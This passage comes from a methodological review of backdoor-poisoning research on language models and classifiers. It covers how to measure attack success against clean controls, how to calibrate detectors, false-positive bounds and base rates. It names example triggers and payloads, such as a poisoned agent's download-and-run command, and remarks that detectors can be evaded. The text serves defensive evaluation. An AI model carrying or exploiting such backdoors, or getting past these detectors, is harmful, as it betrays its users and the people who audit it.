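The omission matters more for another result in the same paper. Li and colleagues poisoned ten film-review classifiers with the trigger "Tell me seriously", then replaced the trigger with each of 20 words of praise, such as "excellent". These words had a median ASR of 13% and a maximum of 34%. In models poisoned with "fabulous magnificent", the median was 42% and the maximum 73%. The difference supports their view that the second backdoor had spread to other words of praise. But these figures don't show whether the first backdoor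 had spread at all. Clean versions of this model were 93.69% accurate, so they presumably labelled about 6% of negative reviews as positive even without an added word. Adding "excellent" to a negative review would probably raise that rate in any model.

Li and colleagues also showed that ordinary words can strongly mislead a clean classifier. They searched for three-word strings that made a clean Flan-T5-small model classify negative reviews as positive. The best, "infectious thoroughly incontournable" (the last word is French for "unmissable"), made the model do so with near-certainty on average. It was slightly more effective than "Tell me seriously" was on a poisoned model. "Tell me seriously" contains no praise, so it would probably have little effect on a clean model. The researchers could have checked this by testing the phrase on the clean models they already had.

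### How many prompts a small effect needs

When the clean and poisoned rates are close, chance may explain the difference. Suppose a researcher gives 200 triggered prompts to each model. The payload appears on 4 of them in the clean control and 9 in the poisoned model, so the rates are 2.0% and 4.5% and $\Delta$ is 2.5 points. The usual approximation for the 95% interval is

$$\Delta \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1 - p_k)}{n_k} + \frac{p_0(1 - p_0)}{n_0}}$$

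where $p_k$ and $p_0$ are the two rates and $n_k$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of prompts. The square root is about 0.0177, so the interval runs from about −1 to 6 points. The poisoned model had more than twice as many successes, but the result is compatible with no effect and also with one of 6 points.

Since both models received the same prompts, the researcher can also compare their results prompt by prompt. In the clearest case, the four prompts that worked on the control also worked on the poisoned model, and five more worked only on the poisoned model. If the poison made no difference, each of those five would have been equally likely to work only on the control instead. The chance that all five would favour the same model is then 1 in 16, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

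With 2,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 3.6 points. The interval can also be fairly narrow when the control never succeeds. If a clean agent fails on all of 1,000 prompts, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%. Hu and colleagues found that with 2,500 poisoned documents, their lowest count, the agent produced the payload on 1.4% of about 1,000 triggered prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain even this low rate, because the same tasks never produced the payload without the trigger.

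### Why several training runs are needed

Testing more prompts measures the difference between the poisoned model and the clean one more precisely. It doesn't show whether the poison caused that difference, because two clean models trained from different random seeds may also differ.

In the invented example, suppose the researcher trains two more models of each kind. The new controls have success rates of 1% and 3%, and the new poisoned models have 1.5% and 2.5%. The average is now 2.0% for the controls and 2.8% for the poisoned models. The effect has shrunk from 2.5 points to 0.8 because the first poisoned model happened to have a high rate.

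To take this variation into account, the researcher can treat each training run as one observation. The standard error of the effect is then

$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{s_k^2}{m_k} + \frac{s_0^2}{m_0}}$$

where $m_k$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean runs, and $s_k$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of their success rates. With a single run of either kind, there is no way to calculate its standard deviation.

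The agents trained by Hu and colleagues show how much a single run can mislead. For the largest model with the rare string as its trigger, the ASR averaged 10.5% over three runs. One run had an ASR of 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged just under 6%. Hu and colleagues used the 20.0% run as the starting point for testing lower poison counts, with one run per count. The ASR was 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of the data and 1.4% when it made up only 0.0005%. They attribute the higher ASR with less poison to chance variation between runs. They had only one clean model of each size, but this is a smaller problem here than it would be for most payloads because every clean model had a rate of zero.

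Souly and colleagues reported the median of five runs for each Llama setting. *CSO-LLM* reports ten runs per setting, which is better still. For one backdoor in a topic classifier, the average ASR was 82.08% with a standard deviation of 6.54 points. The standard error of the average is therefore about 2 points with ten runs, whereas it would be nearly 4 with three.

### What a strict success rate misses

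Success rates also depend on what counts as the payload. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered question with "Request denied." After a defender tries to remove the backdoor, the model answers "Sorry, I have to deny this request" instead. A program that searches for the original sentence would report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, although users still get no help.

A tester can catch this by measuring how many good answers the trigger takes away:

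$$\text{Loss} = 1 - \frac{G(f_k, t)}{G(f_0, t)}$$

Here $G$ is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer. If this share is 80% for the clean control and 20% for the poisoned model, the trigger has eliminated 75% of the good answers, regardless of how the model words its refusals. The control is needed because even a clean model gives some bad answers that the backdoor didn't cause.

In the capital-city experiments, Khilar counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the answer the user suggested. If a user suggested Quito as the capital of Peru and the trigger made the model answer Bogotá, the attack would count as a failure even though the answer was wrong. Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal this error either, because it is measured only on prompts without the trigger.

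A looser definition, by contrast, can count harmless outputs as successes. Hu and colleagues accepted any version of the download command that fetched the attacker's address and ran the result. They then had another language model judge whether the commands would work. It approved 98.5% of them for the file-path trigger and 93.7% for the rare string. If a looser definition also counts outputs that clean models produce, the control's rate will rise too, so the same definition has to apply to both models. Both also need the same number of attempts at each prompt.

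No definition of ASR covers behaviour outside the triggered test prompts. Hughes and colleagues compared their poisoned models with a clean fine-tune on four general tests. Accuracy hardly changed on three of them, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. They conclude that this kind of poisoning changes behaviour even without the trigger. That is plausible, but we would also expect differences in both directions from random variation between fine-tuning runs. Several clean fine-tunes would show how much the score varies without poisoning. Hughes and colleagues also found that a trigger can affect tasks it wasn't meant for. When they trained a model to call code safe if a certain word appeared, the word also made it call other things safe.

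### Controls trained on unverified data

A control model is clean only of the poison that the researchers know about. Hu and colleagues trained their clean agents on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of text from the public web. Nobody has read all of it, and the researchers assume in their threat model that an outsider could slip documents into this kind of data, so their clean models could contain somebody else's backdoor.

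This usually doesn't invalidate the comparison. Both models learned from the same web text, so an unknown backdoor with a different trigger would be present in both and wouldn't affect $\Delta$. If the web text contained the same trigger and payload, the control would also show the payload, and $\Delta$ would be too small. The clean agents' rate was zero, so that is unlikely here.

The distinction matters more in fine-tuning experiments, where the clean control starts from a base model that another company has trained. Suppose the base model already has a backdoor, and its trigger works 90% of the time both after clean fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on a suspicious dataset. The effect is zero, which correctly shows that the dataset didn't cause the behaviour, but the model isn't safe because it still has the backdoor.

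Someone who receives only a finished model may be unable to train a proper control. Li and colleagues propose making "clean" variants by fine-tuning copies of the suspect model on a small set of trusted examples. They use these variants to choose settings for their detector, but the variants would be poor controls for measuring the effect of poisoning. In *When the World Lies*, fine-tuning on clean data at the lowest learning rate left the backdoor almost fully effective. If the same happened to a copy of a suspect language model, the copy would also respond to the trigger, and subtracting its success rate from the suspect model's would hide the backdoor.

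## How clean control models calibrate backdoor detectors

A backdoor detector gives a finished model a score, and higher scores are more suspicious. A score of 3.6 is alarming if clean models score around 1, but unremarkable if they often score 4. Anyone using a detector therefore needs to run it on clean models to learn which scores are normal.

### Setting a threshold

A simple rule is to run the detector on $n$ clean models and flag any model that scores higher than all of them:

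$$\text{flag } f \ \text{ if } \ S(f) > \tau, \qquad \tau = \max_{i = 1, \dots, n} S(c_i)$$

Here $S$ is the score, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the clean models and $\tau$ is the threshold. Suppose five clean models score 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.6, so the threshold is 3.6. The detector would flag a poisoned model that scores 4.5 and miss one that scores 3.3. A threshold of 3.2 would catch both, but it would also flag one of the five clean models.

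With the threshold at 3.6, the detector flags none of the five clean models. This says nothing about its false positive rate, because no model can score above the maximum of a group it belongs to. To measure the rate, a tester needs clean models that played no part in setting the threshold. If a new clean model comes from the same training recipe as the others, each of the $n + 1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score, so

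$$P\big(S(c_{\text{new}}) > \tau\big) = \frac{1}{n + 1}$$

If the threshold is the highest score among the clean models, the expected false positive rate is 50% with one clean model, about 17% with five, and 1% with 99. Adding clean models can raise the threshold but never lower it, so the detector can also miss more backdoors. Many detectors instead set the threshold so that a fixed share of clean models, such as 5%, score above it.

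The same separation matters for every other choice a developer makes while looking at the models. In TrojAI, the US programme on backdoor detection, the test teams kept their test models secret and ran the detectors themselves. Reese and colleagues consider this crucial because the detectors easily overfitted to the development models or to the peculiarities of a single round.

### Scoring each token against clean fine-tunes

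Khilar's detector, which looks for trigger words in a model's weights, depends on clean models at several stages. It starts with a reference model, a clean fine-tune of the same base model, and subtracts its weights from those of the suspect. If the suspect learned to watch for a certain word, the difference should be largest in the weights that process that word. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the detector calculates

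$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \big\lVert \Delta W^{M}\, x[k] \big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of weight matrices in one layer, $\Delta W^M$ is the difference in matrix $M$, and $x[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. Khilar obtains $x[k]$ by running the base model, which the auditor already trusts, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model.

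These raw scores are nearly useless because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning, with or without a backdoor. Their scores are high because of how the base model represents them. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's.

The detector therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

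$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparing clean fine-tunes in pairs, and five fine-tunes give ten pairs. If the token "answer" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 across the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is 1. If "ledger" scores 4 and averages 1, with the same standard deviation, its $z$ is 6, so it ranks higher than "answer". With only ten pairs, a token's scores may be almost identical by chance, which would make $s(k)$ tiny and $z(k)$ huge. Khilar prevents this by setting a minimum for $s(k)$.

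For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, after filtering out punctuation and short fragments. On three triggers that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised scores identified part of the trigger every time and the raw scores never did. He then fixed the method before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of model, and it identified a token from the trigger in all of them. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. However, all the models had half a billion parameters or fewer, and an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it.

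To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the highest $z$ of any token in that model with the highest $z$ in clean models. He sets this threshold using clean models that are neither the reference nor part of the averages. The comparison is needed because some token ranks first even in a clean model. A fixed cutoff of 3 wouldn't help, because about 66 of the 49,152 tokens would exceed it by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution.

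### Clean models trained with a different recipe

This calibration assumes that the clean models resemble the suspect in everything except the backdoor. Khilar tested the assumption with clean models trained at a quarter of his usual learning rate. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector wrongly flagged them. A lower learning rate produces smaller weight changes, so the reference model's changes presumably made up more of the difference between it and the tested model than they would between two ordinary clean models, which pushed the scores outside the normal range.

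To address this, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models before subtracting them. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still caught all 50 backdoored models in the same experiment. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

The remedy makes sense, but six models are weak evidence for it. Two false alarms in six are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The two models that revealed the problem also showed it was fixed, so they aren't an independent test of the remedy. New clean models with other learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data would be a better test.

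Other detectors have similar trouble. Reese and colleagues found that many of the TrojAI detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Model size can matter too. Khilar cites another study by Lelle, in which the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for a detector of poisoned adapters fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Thresholds set at one model size also didn't work at another.

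More elaborate calibration can make detection worse if there are few clean models. The highest $z$ from Khilar's clean models ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across layers, so noise in one layer could hide the trigger's signal in a quieter one. He tried dividing each layer's scores by the highest clean value there, but then recovered the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The division shrank scores most in the noisiest layers, which were the ones that fine-tuning changed most and where the trigger's signal was usually strongest. The divisor was also unreliable, since two clean models could differ by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 in the same layer.

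### What an absence of false alarms proves

A detector that flags no clean models may be very good, or its developers may have tested very few. If its true false positive rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent clean models without a false alarm with probability $(1 - p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains reasonably plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

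This gives a 95% upper bound on the false positive rate:

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

For Khilar's six clean models, the bound is 39%, even ignoring that two of them prompted the remedy. His threshold for a third type of model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, is based on a single clean model, so by the formula for the maximum, another clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it. The backdoored Qwen models scored well above the threshold in some cases, at 1.34 to 4.52 times its value. But clean models can differ by more than a factor of two within a layer, so 1.34 is not a comfortable margin.

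The same question arises for the method in *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, which Khilar treats as the standard to beat. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, so the scanner samples text from the suspect model to try to recover poisoned examples. It finds strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how closely their effects on the model's attention and output match those of a trigger. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

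The detection rate is 88%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 96%. The absence of false positives is harder to interpret, because Khilar doesn't say how many clean models were tested. With ten clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 26%, and with 41 it could be as high as 7%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and that the scanner is mainly meant for fixed triggers.

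A trigger defined by meaning may leave no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the payload. The test used a single sampling setting, while the scanner tries 510, so the full scanner might have done better. Still, the 88% figure probably doesn't apply to triggers defined by meaning.

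### Twelve false alarms in 48 clean models

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested its detector on 48 clean image classifiers, and the detector flagged 12 of them. That is a false positive rate of 25%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 40%. If it had flagged none, its false positive rate would probably be below 6%.

Their detector tries to work out which class a backdoor targets. It trains a small adapter towards each class in turn and measures how much the adapter has to change the model. If the model already contains a shortcut to a class, a small change in a direction the weights already favour should be enough. The score for class $c$ is

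$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c)$$

where $z_C$ measures how well the change lines up with the existing weights and $z_E$ measures its size, both relative to the other classes. The detector calculates this score twice, using real images of each class and then using images generated from the model itself. If both versions pick the same class, it treats the model as backdoored.

When the two versions agreed on a heavily poisoned model, they had found the right class 98% of the time. But this figure comes from tests in which every model had a backdoor, so it doesn't show how often they agree when there is none. The clean models supply that comparison:

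| Models | Number tested | Both versions agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of the data poisoned | 120 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% of the data poisoned | 24 | 46% |
| Ten classes, no poison | 24 | 42% |
| 43 or 100 classes, no poison | 24 | 8% |

With 20% poison, agreement is much more common than in clean models. With 1% poison, it is about as common as in clean models with ten classes, so agreement is very weak evidence of a backdoor. Arazzi and Nocera acknowledge that agreement means little at this level of poisoning.

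They explain that false alarms become rarer as the number of classes grows because two independent choices are then less likely to coincide. That can explain only part of the pattern, since two random choices among ten classes would agree 10% of the time, not 42%. Both versions probably react to the same quirk of the clean model, such as a slight bias towards one class.

Another result from Arazzi and Nocera shows that judging a detector on poisoned models alone can be misleading. When they added measurements from the model's last layer, the detector found the right class for 90.9% of poisoned models, up from 86.7%. But it also raised false alarms for about two-thirds of a set of clean models that had caused none before. They kept the original version as the default.

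How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Here, detection leads straight to an automatic repair, which lowered the accuracy of the 12 clean models by an average of 2.7 percentage points and never more than 4.7. A user might accept that loss, but a false positive rate of 25% would be much harder to accept if each alarm meant rejecting a supplier's model.

### Clean models that fooled several detectors

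TrojAI provides a much larger sample of clean models. Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each team and counted a model as flagged if the detector gave it more than a 50% probability of being poisoned. They then looked for clean models that at most half of these detectors had classified correctly. A false alarm from one detector may reflect a quirk of that detector, but if several make the same mistake, the model itself is probably unusual.

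Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, met this description. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of those rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three.

This figure sets a minimum for the average false positive rate across teams, though it is not the rate of any one detector. At least half of the teams misclassified each of these models, so the average was at least half of 7%, or about 3.6%. In the two worst rounds, it was at least 7%. The true averages were probably higher, because these minimums ignore clean models that only a minority of detectors flagged.

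Reese and colleagues then asked what the misclassified models had in common. For each training setting, they compared the models with 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size. They measured the distance between two groups by

$$D = \max_x \big| F_A(x) - F_B(x) \big|$$

where $F_A(x)$ is the share of group A with a value of at most $x$, and $F_B(x)$ is the same for group B. If the misclassified models were further from the random groups than 95% of the random groups were from one another, the researchers counted the setting as significant.

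In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist misleading inputs by training it on them, and the misclassified models tended to have had the strongest form of it. Round 5 showed the same tendency, but other settings also passed. Half of the 36 models misclassified in that round were trained on the same grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Adversarial training and an unusual dataset both make a clean model less typical, so these false alarms may have the same cause as those Khilar produced by changing the learning rate.

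The evidence linking false alarms to adversarial training is limited. The link didn't appear in every round, and detectors correctly classified many models that had strong adversarial training. Round 4 had only six misclassified models, and with a 95% cut-off, about one in 20 irrelevant settings would pass by chance. Nobody retrained the same models with and without adversarial training to see whether the false alarms disappeared.

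Reese and colleagues suspected that these models had natural vulnerabilities that the detectors flagged as backdoors. Their patch experiment had shown that clean models can have such vulnerabilities, but they say further analysis is needed to determine whether the misclassified models do. They nevertheless conclude that the programme overcame the problem of false positives from natural vulnerabilities. That claim goes further than their analysis supports, and elsewhere they call false positives a persistent challenge.

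### Weak backdoors

The TrojAI test teams left out poisoned models whose triggers worked too rarely. But an attacker may accept a weak backdoor if its trigger will appear in the model's inputs many times. Such a backdoor may require fewer poisoned samples, and it might also be harder to detect.

Reese and colleagues tested this using the models the programme had rejected. In a round on question answering, they measured backdoor strength by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely the answers to triggered questions match the payload. Models had to score above 0.75 to be in the official test, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. They ran all the teams' detectors on the rejected models, using the clean models from the official test for comparison. The detectors did almost as well as before, with the median AUC falling by less than 0.05.

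The results were much less consistent in a later round on large language models, where official backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but enough to show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on weak ones.

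The detectors may have done well in the question-answering round because they detected training settings rather than the backdoors themselves. The backdoors in that round were unintentionally weak, perhaps because of settings that were less common among the clean models. Testing the detectors on clean models trained with those same settings would show whether this happened.

Poisoning can also leave traces in the weights after the backdoor is gone. One of Khilar's models had a backdoor that no longer worked after further training, but his method still ranked part of the trigger first. Flagging that model doesn't count as a false positive, because it had learned from poisoned samples, but a user who cares only about its behavior might see it as one.

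### Flagging inputs instead of models

Some detectors check each incoming prompt instead of the model, and block prompts that seem to contain a trigger. Their false positive rate is the share of clean inputs they block, so it can't be compared directly with the share of clean models that other detectors wrongly flag.

One such detector is UNMASK, which *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* introduces for language models that write by filling in hidden words. It looks for a word that strongly affects the answer but doesn't fit the rest of the prompt. The score for each token $x_i$ is

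$$\varphi(x_i) = \text{Infl}(x_i) \times \frac{m(x_i)}{m(x_i) + c(x_i)}$$

$\text{Infl}(x_i)$ measures how much the model's predicted answer changes when the token is hidden. The model also estimates how likely the hidden token is, both with the rest of the prompt visible, $c(x_i)$, and with the whole prompt hidden, $m(x_i)$. Suppose the word "sudo" appears in a question about baking. If $m$ is 0.001 and $c$ is 0.00001, the fraction $m/(m+c)$ is 0.99, so the word keeps almost all of its influence score. For "oven", $c$ might be 0.2 and $m$ 0.0005, which would make the fraction 0.0025 and give "oven" a low score even if it strongly affected the answer.

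Each prompt gets the score of its most suspicious token. To set the threshold, the researchers ran 50 clean prompts through the model and took the third-highest score. They tested this threshold on 50 other clean prompts and 50 with a trigger, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the prompts. A new clean prompt should exceed the third-highest of 50 scores with probability 3/51, or about 5.9%. On models that had never been poisoned, the researchers measured false positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6%, close to this prediction.

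UNMASK also caught nearly all the triggers. Its accuracy in these tests was between 94% and 97%. The highest accuracy one would expect at this threshold is about 97%, because half of the test prompts are clean and UNMASK would flag about 6% of those even if it caught every trigger.

UNMASK calibrates its threshold on the suspect model itself, so it needs clean prompts but no clean model. The threshold is meant to flag about one clean prompt in 20 on any model, so a flagged prompt is weak evidence that the model has a backdoor. If 50 clean prompts each had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, UNMASK would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one on a clean model. To judge the suspect model, a tester would have to show that it produces more flags, or higher scores, than clean models do on the same prompts.

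The clean prompts also have to resemble those that users will send. In a larger test on one backdoored model, the false positive rate at the same threshold was 2.4% for the shortest prompts and 7.0% for some longer ones. Prompts on unfamiliar subjects or in another language could differ more.

A poor choice of clean inputs can also make a detector look better than it is. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a language model's internal signals whether a backdoor was active. With ordinary text as the clean examples, the probes did well even on the signals that enter the first layer, before the model has done any processing, because they had only learned to recognise the last word of the trigger. When the researchers ended the clean examples with that word too, the probes did no better than chance on those signals.

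After about four layers, the probes did well with either kind of clean example, so they were probably detecting the backdoor itself. The median AUC in the best layer was 0.993. The false trigger serves the same purpose here as a similar but wrong trigger in an attack study. But these probes were trained on examples that contained the real trigger, which a defender usually wouldn't have.

### When poisoned models are rare

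Even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms if few models are backdoored. Suppose one model in 1,000 in a public repository is backdoored, and a detector catches 88% of the backdoored models and flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Of the 1,087 flagged models, 88, or about 8%, are backdoored.

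In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models that are poisoned, $d$ the detection rate and $p$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\, p}$$

The table gives this probability for a detection rate of 88%:

| False positive rate | Half of all models poisoned | 1 in 1,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.7% |
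| 1% | 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 47% |

About half of the TrojAI models contain a backdoor. A detector whose alarms are nearly always right in such a test could be wrong most of the time in a repository. (Nobody knows what share of public models is poisoned, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration.)

For half of the flagged models in this repository to be poisoned, the detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing a rate this low would require testing about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. Training that many small classifiers is feasible, but training that many large language models would be very expensive, and they would also have to cover the repository's range of training recipes.

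An option that takes less work is to treat a flag as a reason for a second test. Khilar points out that an auditor with a candidate word can try it on the suspect model. If this test confirmed all 88 poisoned models and wrongly confirmed 1% of the 999 clean ones, about 90% of the confirmed models would be poisoned.

This calculation assumes the second test makes different mistakes from the detector. If the detector found its candidate by searching for words that make the model misbehave, the second test would mostly repeat the search. In a clean film-review classifier, "tomatoes" would pass both. Khilar's method avoids this because it chooses the word from the weights alone. If that word makes the suspect model misbehave but has no effect on clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the result is much stronger evidence of a planted trigger.
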